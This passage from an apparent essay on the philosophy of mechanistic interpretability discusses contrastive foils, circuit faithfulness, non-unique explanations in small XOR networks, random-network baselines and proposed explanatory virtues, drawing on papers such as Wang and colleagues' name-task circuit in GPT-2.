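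How closely a circuit's logit difference matches the model's is a poor guide to whether the account is completely true. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46. But the larger circuit is the truer description, because the smaller one leaves out heads that affect the scores, including two that push against the right answer.

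They therefore proposed a stricter test, which they call completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, then removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should leave the two with similar logit differences. This held when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that would produce the largest mismatch, they found some that left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the model's original logit difference of 3.56. So something relevant that the full model does is missing from the account.

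New predictions provide better evidence. If GPT-2 avoids "John" because the name is repeated, then repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. The researchers tried texts in which John and Mary go to the store, the middle sentence reads "Mary had a good day", and the last one begins "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model scored the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the middle sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have devised these texts without knowing the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" too, which their account does not cover.

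The researchers present other statements in the paper only as potential explanations. They speculate that the negative name movers help the model hedge its predictions, which reduces the training penalty when it is wrong. They suggest that the backups exist because the model was trained with dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random and so would favor a model with spares. Both ideas would explain the heads if true, but the patching experiments don't test either.

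### One circuit for two mechanisms

All these figures are averages over many sentences, so they don't show whether the model handles every sentence in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens if it doesn't by mixing two tasks and letting an automatic method find a single circuit for both.

For GPT-2 small, the tasks were the one with the names and one in which the model continues a repeated list. After "David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary John Sam", for example, it should say "Rachel". The method ranked the connections between the model's parts by their estimated effect on the logit difference, and kept the top 5%. Rai and colleagues scored each circuit as follows:

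faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here m is the average logit difference, C the circuit, G the full model, and ∅ the model with every component's activity replaced by its activity on an altered prompt. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it matches ∅. Scores can also be negative or exceed 1.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on names | Faithfulness on lists |
|---|---|---|
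| Names only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Lists only | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The first two circuits do badly on each other's task, which suggests that GPT-2 uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet the circuit from the mixture does as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Of its connections, 39% are shared only with the circuit for names, 32% only with the circuit for lists, 27% with both and 2% with neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily take it for a single mechanism.

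The same thing happened with larger models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single circuit found from a mixture of addition and questions about which object is in which box scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The separate circuits scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks, and −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's. It doesn't happen every time. With a cruder method of ranking the connections, the mixed circuit for this pair scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on the boxes. Rai and colleagues conclude only that a high score doesn't rule out a mixture.

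They then looked for different mechanisms within a single task. In the name task, they varied the order of the names, added a third person, put the sentence in the passive, or replaced the names with labels such as "Person X". They compared 21 pairs of these variants across three models. In three pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit. In 14 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in four, neither did. None of the seven pairs in GPT-2 small was among the three where both circuits transferred.

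This is weaker evidence than the deliberate mixture. If a circuit works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other. The ranking of connections is also approximate, so two circuits can differ even where the model's computations are alike. The 0.63 is not comparable with the 87%, because Rai and colleagues scored these automatically found circuits differently from the one Wang and colleagues traced by hand.

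If someone used the mixed circuit to explain why GPT-2 said "Mary", the explanation would include the connections responsible, but also many that serve only the lists. It would therefore fail Halpern and Pearl's third condition, that an explanation contain nothing superfluous. To avoid this, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples into groups before looking for circuits, according to which connections seem to matter for each example. On GPT-2's mixture, this produced seven groups, none of which mixed the two tasks. Within a single task, sorting helped mainly where the variants differed most clearly, and otherwise it was often no better than sorting at random.

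Anyone making a general claim such as "GPT-2 finds the indirect object by spotting the repeated name" therefore needs to say which cases it covers, just as with the claim about extra income in the example of the invented bank.

### Choosing the foil when the model makes a mistake

Wang and colleagues' templates supply an obvious foil, because every sentence contains exactly two names. When a model makes an error in a long answer, there may be thousands of tokens it could have produced instead. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, therefore needed a rule for choosing the foil, and theirs has four steps:

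1. Find the first token at which the answer goes wrong. Four language models each propose one, and people check the proposals on which at least two agree.
2. Among the ten tokens that the model itself scored highest at that point, take the highest-ranked one that would have put the answer back on a correct course.
3. If there is none, look through the top ten of a stronger model in the same family, and failing that, choose a token by hand.
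4. Keep the pair only if the wrong token's logit is more than 1 above the foil's.

(The imagined model's error about Australia would just miss the last requirement, since "Sydney" was ahead of "Canberra" by exactly 1.)

The researchers collected errors from small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks: IFEval (instruction following), MATH, EvalPlus (programming) and GAIA2 (acting as an assistant with tools). They used layer-wise relevance propagation to divide each logit difference among the tokens of the prompt. This method works backwards from the output, assigning shares of the difference at each layer to the activity that fed into it. A token with a positive share favoured the error, and one with a negative share favoured the foil.

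In one case, a user asked for an itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style without any commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then added a comma. The method compared the comma with the foil "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but the method gave it no negative share. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the word's share was clearly negative. The explanation is that the instruction had too little influence on the small model, which fits Lipton's idea that a contrastive explanation can cite something's absence. Too little weight on a relevant token was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

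The rule excluded most errors. It gave a usable pair for 41% of the errors on MATH but only 17% to 21% on each of the other benchmarks, usually because no foil would have corrected the answer. For most of the remaining errors on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the researchers could see what had gone wrong from the shares of the prompt's tokens alone. An appendix analyses 57 errors from the benchmarks other than GAIA2, and the prompt's tokens were enough to explain 34 of them (60%). For the other 23, the researchers traced the shares through the model's layers, which explained some errors but left many of those on MATH unexplained. For example, one model had written "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" and continued with "0" where it needed "1", and knowing which words influenced that digit does not show how the model got its arithmetic wrong.

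"Informative" is also a matter of judgement. Two people who sorted the errors at first agreed on only 47% to 71% of them, depending on the benchmark. After discussing their criteria, they agreed on 88% of a further set from EvalPlus.

Tan and colleagues checked whether the shares are true by masking the highest-ranked tokens in 60 cases. Masking an average of 1.7 tokens was enough to make the model drop its error in every case. This is good evidence that those tokens mattered, but it tests a slightly different claim from the explanation's. The shares are meant to explain why the model wrote a comma rather than "and", whereas the test counts any output other than a comma as a success.

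Long prompts may need particular caution, and those in GAIA2 averaged over 12,000 tokens. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) tested four other methods of highlighting influential words on cases where they knew which passage a model had relied on. All four became less accurate as the text grew longer.

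Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose the foil differently. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, they compare the correct answer to a question with its highest-scoring rival. They study models that send each token through a few of many "expert" sub-networks, and measure how swapping an expert changes the difference between the two scores. They fix both tokens before making any swaps. If they picked the top rival again after each swap, the measured effect might come partly from a change of rival. They treat the choice of score as part of the explanation they are testing.

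### A foil in the prompt

The foil can also be another prompt. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi 2026) compares a model's computations for "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". At any layer, researchers can translate the numbers for the last word into tokens by treating them as if they came from the final layer. In the middle layers of Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, this gives much the same list for both prompts, with words such as "not", "made" and "more". Tuomi subtracts one set of numbers from the other before translating. Hot minus cold then gives "delicious" and "flavor", while cold minus hot gives "grooming" and "Bark". The subtraction removes what the prompts share, much as the logit difference removes the score for "some name or other".

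The subtraction works well only if the prompts are closely matched, and Tuomi gives three rules for this:

- Begin both prompts with the same few words, such as "My grandmother said that". The numbers for the very first token are about twenty times as large as those for the rest, so even a capital letter in one prompt and not the other can swamp the result.
- Take the reading at a word that both prompts share. Tuomi compared reading a novel with watching a lecture. When both prompts ended in "dull", the lists contained "literary" and "lectures". When one ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", word endings such as "ly" and "ers" took over.
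- To find what the model has stored for later, take the reading where both prompts have the same likely next word. After both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", Phi-2 expects "is". The difference at "Japan" then gives words such as "city" on one side and "denomination" on the other. One word later, at "is", the expected next words differ, and the lists contain "Tokyo" and "yen".

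Tuomi picked the most illustrative of several hundred readings, so these lists don't show how often the method works. In five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the top ten words for the same distinction were almost entirely different, with an average overlap of 0.08. A word can also appear in the difference without the model using what that word represents. Tuomi used activation patching to confirm the explanation of "hot dog" in Phi-2, but relied on readings and related tests for two other models.

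### Does another foil make the explanation less true?

Tuomi describes what a contrast reveals as "chosen, not discovered". This may seem to threaten the factive standard, because it is unclear what an explanation is true of if the researcher's choice of foil determines it.

Consider an invented version of the sentence about Mary and John in which three parts of a network contribute directly to the final scores.

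| Part | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | "Mary" minus "John" | "Mary" minus "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the name that occurs once | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Signals that a person is due | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Favours common words | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | −9 |
| Total | 14 | 11 | 12 | 3 | 2 |

When the foil is "John", the copying part fully explains why GPT-2 picks "Mary". When the foil is "the", the main reason for "Mary" is that the sentence calls for a person, while the preference for common words strongly favors "the". The two explanations cite different parts, but both follow from the same three columns of scores. The researcher chooses which columns to compare, but the scores don't depend on anyone's interests.

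The two explanations would conflict only if they made different claims about the same difference. Changing the foil changes the question, so both answers can be fully true. The differences are still related. Whatever researchers do to a network, the change in "Mary" minus "the" must equal the change in "Mary" minus "John" plus the change in "John" minus "the". If three published results broke this rule, at least one would be wrong.

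Agreement between foils is not necessarily a sign of accuracy. Tan and colleagues tried three other foils for each of 12 errors, and on average 7.51 of the ten most influential tokens stayed the same, so their conclusions don't depend heavily on the exact choice of foil. But the two or three tokens that changed may correctly answer the new question, and a token that appears in every list could be there because of a fault in the method.

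Leaving out the foil affects whether an explanation is true. In the invented network, "The copying part explains why the model said 'Mary'" is misleading because, without the signal that a person is due, "the" would have won by 5 points. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that certain heads in GPT-2 favour the right name over the wrong one, but they didn't test the broader claim that the circuit "produces" the name.

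Researchers can also mislead without stating anything false by trying many foils and reporting the one with the neatest explanation. Fixing the foil in advance, as Xu and colleagues do, guards against this. So does a rule like Tan's, as long as the researchers report how many cases it excluded.

Sometimes no foil is suitable. On IFEval, the search for a token that would have corrected the answer excluded 67% of the errors. Asking why the model wrote this token rather than the correct one assumes that there was a correct one, so for those errors, as van Fraassen would say, the question does not arise. Using the nearest plausible token anyway would accurately explain a contrast that had little to do with the failure. Tan and colleagues suggest comparing whole phrases or reasoning steps instead, which would suit errors that build up over many tokens.

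## Small networks with many perfect but incompatible explanations

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for choosing between two names, but their tests do not show whether a quite different circuit would also have passed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this question in networks so small that a computer can try a large share of all possible explanations. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the usual tests. In their networks, several explanations almost always passed, and sometimes hundreds of thousands did.

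### Two ways to search a network

The main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), so it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a simple function to the result. A mechanistic explanation has to identify the logical steps that turn the inputs into the output and the neurons that carry out those steps.

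Some researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret it. To imitate this approach, Méloux and colleagues tested every sub-network with the rest of the network deleted and kept those that still computed XOR without error. For each neuron in these circuits, they chose a cut-off, counted activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and looked for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the result. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in all.

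Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues took two logical formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that might carry each formula's intermediate steps. They tested each candidate with a form of activation patching to see whether the output changed as it should under the formula. With just two formulas, they found 159 perfect mappings onto the network, including some for each formula.

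### When two explanations conflict

Two explanations can both be true if they describe different behaviours or give different amounts of detail. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different neurons. Here the goal is always to explain how one trained network turns its inputs into its outputs.

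Their appendix lists 24 interpretations of a single circuit from another XOR network. The circuit has two neurons in its first layer (N1 and N2 below) and two in its second (N3 and N4). Two of the interpretations agree on what all four neurons compute:

| Inputs | N1: not both inputs are 1 | N2: both inputs are 0 | N3: N1 is 0 or N2 is 1 | N4: N1 or N2 is 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
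| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

They differ in the last step. In one, the output is 1 whenever N3 is 0, regardless of N4, while the other also requires N4 to be 1. Both fit every row because they would give different outputs only if N3 and N4 were both 0, and no input produces that combination.

But an experimenter can produce it by running the network on the inputs 0 and 1, which make N3 equal 0, and replacing N4's activation with the one it has when both inputs are 1. The first interpretation then predicts an output of 1 and the second an output of 0. The circuit-first method never makes this swap, because it checks interpretations only against the activations that real inputs produce.

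### Larger networks and more training

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks that computed XOR or another simple logical function. As they widened the two middle layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

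The larger figures are undercounts because they leave out many dense circuits, which would have taken too long to check. But the interpretations of different neurons combine, so a few ambiguous neurons can produce thousands of explanations that differ only slightly.

Changing the training conditions changed the number of explanations but didn't remove the problem. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations for each, though the decrease stopped being statistically significant beyond four functions. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of matching algorithms. Even untrained networks that happened to compute the right function had more than one explanation.

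Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show that language models have the same problem, though they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from GPT-2 on the task with the two names. They searched for a sub-network that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two sub-networks have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, yet each scored the right name above the wrong one every time.

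The penalty matters. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports 12 searches of GPT-2 that had no such penalty and differed only in their random starting points. The circuits were about equally faithful, and any two generally shared 50% to 70% of their combined connections.

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for the task in normal operation, not just backups that take over after damage. Their results don't quite establish this, because they tested each sub-network with the rest of the model switched off. When they removed only one of the sub-networks, GPT-2 chose the right name about 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing, even though the model still contained over 90% of the other sub-network, which had done the task perfectly by itself. The few connections the two sub-networks share may be crucial, or the remaining connections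 may interfere. In either case, a sub-network that works alone may do something different inside the full model.

### Passing every test without being true

If two explanations contradict each other, at most one is true. So if both pass every test, at least one false explanation has passed, and passing is not enough to show that an explanation is true. Probability-raising does not help to choose between them either, since each perfect explanation makes the observed output certain.

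This limits what researchers can know from these tests, but it doesn't show that an explanation can be untrue. If an explanation only had to pass these tests, "N4 plays no part" and "N4 has to be 1" would both be correct explanations of the same output from the same network. That is worse than the result Hempel and Oppenheim objected to, where an account was correct in March but not in June, because contradictory accounts would be correct at the same time.

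A defender of non-factive explanation might reply that there is no fact about which algorithm the network follows. Méloux and colleagues mention a possible parallel in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. But the two interpretations of N4 make different predictions. The weights determine what the network would output after the swap, and anyone who has them can calculate it. The reply is more plausible for explanations that would still agree after every possible intervention, but it is also less clear that such explanations conflict.

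### How possibly and how actually

Philosophers distinguish how-possibly models from how-actually models. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) says that a how-possibly model describes parts and activities that could produce a phenomenon, though its author may have no idea whether those parts exist. A how-actually model describes the real parts, what they do, and how they are organized. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. Craver considers how-possibly models useful for exploring the options but "not adequate explanations". He argues that an explanation must be true, "or true enough", and must correctly describe the mechanism at work.

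In these terms, a how-possibly explanation is roughly a potential explanation, and *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* describes one variety this way. Méloux and colleagues' explanations are better supported than the loosest how-possibly models, since the neurons in them exist and the activations fit. Craver has an intermediate category, "how-plausibly", for models that are more or less consistent with what researchers already know about the parts. These explanations belong there until someone tests them further. A few may turn out to be how-actually explanations, but the tests so far don't show which.

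*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) proposes a continuum from how-possibly to how-actually explanation. The paper is about language models as models of human language, but one of its examples is useful here. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model, people from two groups move house if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even mild preferences can lead to almost complete segregation. The model shows that segregation can occur without strong prejudice, but it does not explain how any real city became segregated.

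The 85 perfect circuits support a similar conclusion. Each one shows that XOR can be computed without the neurons and connections outside it. All 85 claims are true and therefore compatible. A conflict arises when someone says that a particular circuit is how the whole network computes XOR.

### Findings where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and standard methods found brain activity that seemed related to the people's emotions. The methods made many comparisons without correcting for the number, so a few were likely to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in AI, where methods for highlighting important inputs, finding concepts and identifying algorithms have all produced convincing findings in networks with random weights.

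The paper tests probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than chance. But probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and the real model's results were not statistically distinguishable from theirs at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the real model's middle layers did better than the copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because a word itself reveals a lot about its part of speech and random processing does not destroy that information. A probe's success alone is therefore not evidence that training created a mechanism.

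The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first state which questions about the network it should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The questions can include what-if questions, such as "What would the output be if this neuron were 0?" The score of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

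Here q is a question drawn from the chosen set, D measures how far apart the two answers are, and E is the average over questions. The best explanation has the lowest score, and it is identifiable if no other explanation ties with it. The paper also recommends repeating the analysis on randomized networks. If none of 20 randomized copies gives as good a result as the real network, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

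Comparing the result from Chen and colleagues with results on random networks would be a useful check, because their search chooses among about 32,500 connections until the task works and so might partly create the ability it finds. But the comparison wouldn't solve the problem of non-uniqueness, since two contradictory explanations could both do far better on the real network than any explanation does on a random one.

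### What to do when several explanations pass

One response is to choose a single explanation by a rule, such as taking the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, and ask why a candidate should be dismissed for having one more neuron than another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example where simplicity can't settle the choice. Two neurons, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The network still works if we delete A or if we delete B, so A alone and B alone are equally small perfect circuits. Swapping the two neurons would leave the network unchanged, so no impartial preference can choose between them. Both are also wrong as accounts of the whole network, which uses A and B. A rule that always selects one candidate would guarantee a unique explanation, but it could select a false one every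 time. The same caution applies to the other virtues that philosophers use to choose between theories.

Another response is to accept several explanations and judge them by their usefulness. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the outputs for ordinary inputs, because all the perfect explanations make the same predictions. It works less well for an engineer who wants to change the network, for example by removing N4, because she needs to know whether the output depends on it.

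A more cautious researcher could claim only what all the surviving explanations share. In all 24 interpretations of the circuit in the appendix, for example, one first-layer neuron signals that the inputs are not both 1, the other signals that both are 0, and later neurons combine the two signals. But their agreement is evidence of truth only if one of them is true, and Méloux and colleagues considered only explanations in which every neuron stands for 0 or 1. The shared part can also become very small. As Chen and colleagues collected 20 sub-networks of GPT-2 for the task with the names, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking.

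The most direct response is to run more tests. In the example of A and B, we can force A to be 1 while the input is 0. The network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0, so that circuit fails. Forcing B to be 1 eliminates the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both neurons. As long as some candidate passes every test, new tests can only reduce the number of perfect explanations. But in a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, and there are far too many to try them all. The paper recommends reporting all the tied explanations until someone finds the right interventions.

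### Which conflicts disappear when the contrast is stated

Some explanations seem to conflict because they address different questions. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that circuits for differently worded versions of the same task had little in common. Each circuit explains the model's outputs for one wording, so the circuits contradict each other only if someone claims that one of them covers the whole task.

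Researchers can also get different answers about the same neurons by comparing them with different alternatives. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other questions about capitals had almost no effect, because these neurons behave nearly the same way whatever the country. So the neurons help explain why the right answer had its full lead rather than one 27% smaller, but not why the model favoured Paris for one question and Stockholm for another.

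Yavuz also studied two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character was often enough to make "Simba" score higher than "Scar". Across three models and a range of such questions, changing all 12 neurons reversed the preference in 28 cases. In 17 of these, either of two smaller groups with no neurons in common was enough to reverse it. An explanation can then truthfully say that one of these groups is enough to change the answer, but not that the answer cannot change without it.

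Naming a foil for the XOR network's output doesn't help choose among the 45,000 explanations, because the output can only be 1 or 0 and they all already explain why it was one rather than the other. Some of the explanations conflict only in notation. For example, the appendix lists "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "neither both inputs are 1 nor both are 0" as separate algorithms, though they can use the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 swapped.

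Other conflicts depend on the cut-off. In half of the 24 interpretations, the cut-off is −0.003 and N1 signals "not both inputs are 1". In the other half, the cut-off is 0.321 and N1 signals "both inputs are 0". N1's activation must therefore be highest when both inputs are 0, lowest when both are 1, and in between when they differ. Both descriptions are true once we specify which activations each one contrasts.

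That leaves a real disagreement about what the later neurons respond to. Suppose both inputs are 0, and an experimenter lowers N1's activation to the level it has when the inputs differ. The output will stay at 0 if the later neurons respond only to the lower cut-off, but change to 1 if they respond to the upper one. The two interpretations of N4 conflict in the same way. They predict different outputs from the same network after the same swap, so no choice of foil can make both true.

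## A proposed list of virtues for mechanistic explanations

Published explanations of larger networks can conflict too. Two research teams analysed how networks learn the same algebraic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, though both explanations looked sound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from this dispute in *Evaluating Explanations* and propose a list of "explanatory virtues" for choosing between conflicting explanations. They apply the virtues to explanations that already count as mechanistic, a term they define in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

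### Four conditions for a valid explanation

On their definition, a valid mechanistic explanation has to meet four conditions:

- **Model-level.** It explains the network itself, which turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token. The surrounding system, with its rule for drawing tokens and perhaps a web search, is a separate matter. "The search was off" may truly explain an app's answer, but it fails this condition.
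- **Ontic.** It refers only to things that exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" fails because there is no aether.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows a chain of causes step by step, without gaps. This excludes explanations that cite only a correlation (ice cream sells better on days with more shark attacks), a purpose (the heart exists to pump blood) or a general law (the rod expanded because all metals expand when heated).
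- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that could turn out wrong. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" makes none.

The second condition is the main reason this standard is factive. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast ontic explanations with "epistemic" ones, which aim to make something understandable or predictable and may use idealizations that don't correspond to anything real. LIME's straight line would therefore fail as a mechanistic account of a bank's classifier, no matter how much it helped the applicant.

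An explanation that refers only to real things can still be false. "Neuron N4 plays no part in the XOR output" refers to a real neuron, but it is false if N4 contributes to that output. The causal-mechanistic condition rules out such explanations because it requires the chain of causes to be the one that produced the output. Together, the two conditions require the explanans to be true of the model.

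Their wording is sometimes looser. They ask for entities that are real "to the best of our knowledge" and reject the aether explanation on the assumption that we do not believe in the aether. Taken literally, these phrases would restore the milder rule that Hempel and Oppenheim rejected, which required only strong evidence. It is better to read the phrases as advice on judging whether an explanation meets the condition. On that reading, at most one of the two conflicting accounts of the algebraic task was valid, although both appeared to be.

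### Matching the model at every layer

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their measure of truth about the model "explanatory faithfulness". Let xᵢ be the activations of the model M at layer i, and let sᵢ be the activations that an explanation says M should have there. The explanation is faithful to M over a range of inputs D to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i, for inputs from D

The explanation has to get the intermediate steps right as well as the output. Suppose a model adds 3 to a number and then doubles the result, but an explanation describes it as doubling the number and then adding 6. Given 5, both produce 16, but the model's intermediate value is 8 and the explanation's is 10. The explanation is faithful only in the weaker sense that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural, which requires the outputs to match.

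The definition's weakness is that it compares only activations that inputs from D produce. The two conflicting interpretations of N4 in the XOR network assign the same activations to every neuron on every input, so both would get a perfect score, although they disagree about what would happen if an experimenter swapped an activation. Elsewhere, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation must match the model's causal structure at each stage. This stronger requirement would exclude at least one of the interpretations.

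### Does a successful network contain an explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network which does well on new data contains an "ur-explanation", an idealized account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Researchers' explanations are faithful to the extent that they match it. To support this belief, they adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument, which says that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. For networks, the argument runs as follows:

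1. Well-trained networks make accurate predictions about data they have never seen.
2. This would be a miracle if what they had learned did not correspond, at least roughly, to entities and laws in the training data and thus in the world.
3. So they probably contain approximately true theories, which researchers can extract.

They then apply the same argument to the researchers. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer very well, and interventions confirm its account of what those activations represent, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

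The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues studied is a problem for the second step. It did well on held-out posts partly because it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". The held-out posts had the same quirk as the training posts, so its success was no miracle. The classifier had found a real pattern in the data but not a truth about atheism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede in a footnote that some networks memorize answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

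This is only a small problem for someone who wants to explain an output, because "it relied on 'Posting'" is still a true explanation of the classifier's answer. The weights guarantee that there is a computation to describe, but not that its structure is simple enough for a person to grasp. Success on new data is some evidence that it is, since a network that had only memorized its training data would do badly, but it doesn't show how long the simplest accurate description would be.

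The second use of the argument depends on how often false explanations pass the tests. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate explanations is true and is certain to pass, and each false one has a 5% chance of passing. About 50 false explanations will then pass, so an explanation that passes has about a 2% chance of being true. With so many false candidates, it is no miracle that some pass. In the XOR networks, thousands of incompatible explanations passed, so false explanations clearly passed often.

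Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the statistical tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak to establish faithfulness. No step in their argument supports their conclusion that the ur-explanation is unique. Even if success shows that a network contains some structure worth finding, that structure may have more than one correct description.

### The virtues and where they come from

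Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanatory virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth. They distinguish virtues from "explanatory values", which are properties that scientists prize, whether or not they should. In their view, scientific explanation aims at truth, but nobody can prove an explanatory theory true, so researchers need signs of truth. The virtues therefore help researchers apply a factive standard and do not replace it.

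| Source | Virtue | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Prior | Fit with background theory |
| Bayesian and Thomas Kuhn | Accuracy | Making the observed data probable |
| Bayesian | Precision | Narrow, risky predictions |
| Bayesian and Thomas Kuhn | Unification | Connecting different observations |
| Thomas Kuhn | Consistency | Freedom from contradiction |
| Thomas Kuhn | Simplicity | Few entities, a short description or a short program |
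| Thomas Kuhn | Fruitfulness | Success on new data |
| Karl Popper | Falsifiability | Predictions that could fail |
| David Deutsch | Being hard to vary | Details that cannot change without loss |
| Hempel and Oppenheim | Lawfulness | Use of general laws |

The first two are the closest to the standards of fitting what is already known and making the output more probable. Bayes' rule shows how they combine. Writing A for the explanation, K for background knowledge and E for the observed output,

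Pr(A|E,K) = Pr(A|K) × [Pr(E|A,K) / Pr(E|K)]

The first factor on the right is the prior. The second factor exceeds 1 exactly when A raises the probability of E. For the association between Australia and Sydney, the two factors are 60% and 70/46, and their product is the 91% the researcher reached earlier.

So the claim that these two virtues are signs of truth follows from the rules of probability, provided the researcher's starting probabilities are sensible. But those rules give only the probability that A is true, not the probability that A explains E, so the result could be just as high for the falling barometer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this problem because their causal-mechanistic condition excludes such explanations before anyone compares virtues.

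Virtues differ in how they indicate truth. "Dropped objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared" is more precise than "dropped objects fall", but it can't be more probable, because it is true only if the vaguer statement is also true. Precision becomes evidence of truth only when a risky prediction succeeds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's examples include Einstein's prediction of how far the sun would bend starlight, which observations during the 1919 eclipse confirmed.

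Simplicity also seems to be a virtue because it makes explanations easier to grasp, even when it doesn't make them more likely to be correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss the "straightforward explanation" of an output, a complete record of the network's calculations on that input. It is undoubtedly true and meets all four of their conditions, but they deny that it is a good explanation, mainly because it is far too complex.

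### Explaining several things at once

The Bayesian virtues include a measure of how well an explanation accounts for observations jointly, over and above how well it accounts for each one:

Co-explanation = log [Pr(E₁,E₂|A) / (Pr(E₁|A) × Pr(E₂|A))]

Suppose that, under a hypothesis, two errors each have a probability of 50% and a joint probability of 45%, perhaps because one faulty part causes both. If the errors were independent, their joint probability would be 25%, so the score is log(0.45/0.25), or about 0.59.

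This measure works for hypotheses that leave the outputs uncertain. But an explanation that makes each error certain also makes the pair certain, so its score is log 1, which is 0. The measure therefore doesn't capture the unification that a complete mechanistic explanation would offer, because an explanation that traced both errors to one part of the model would score no better than two unrelated explanations joined by "and".

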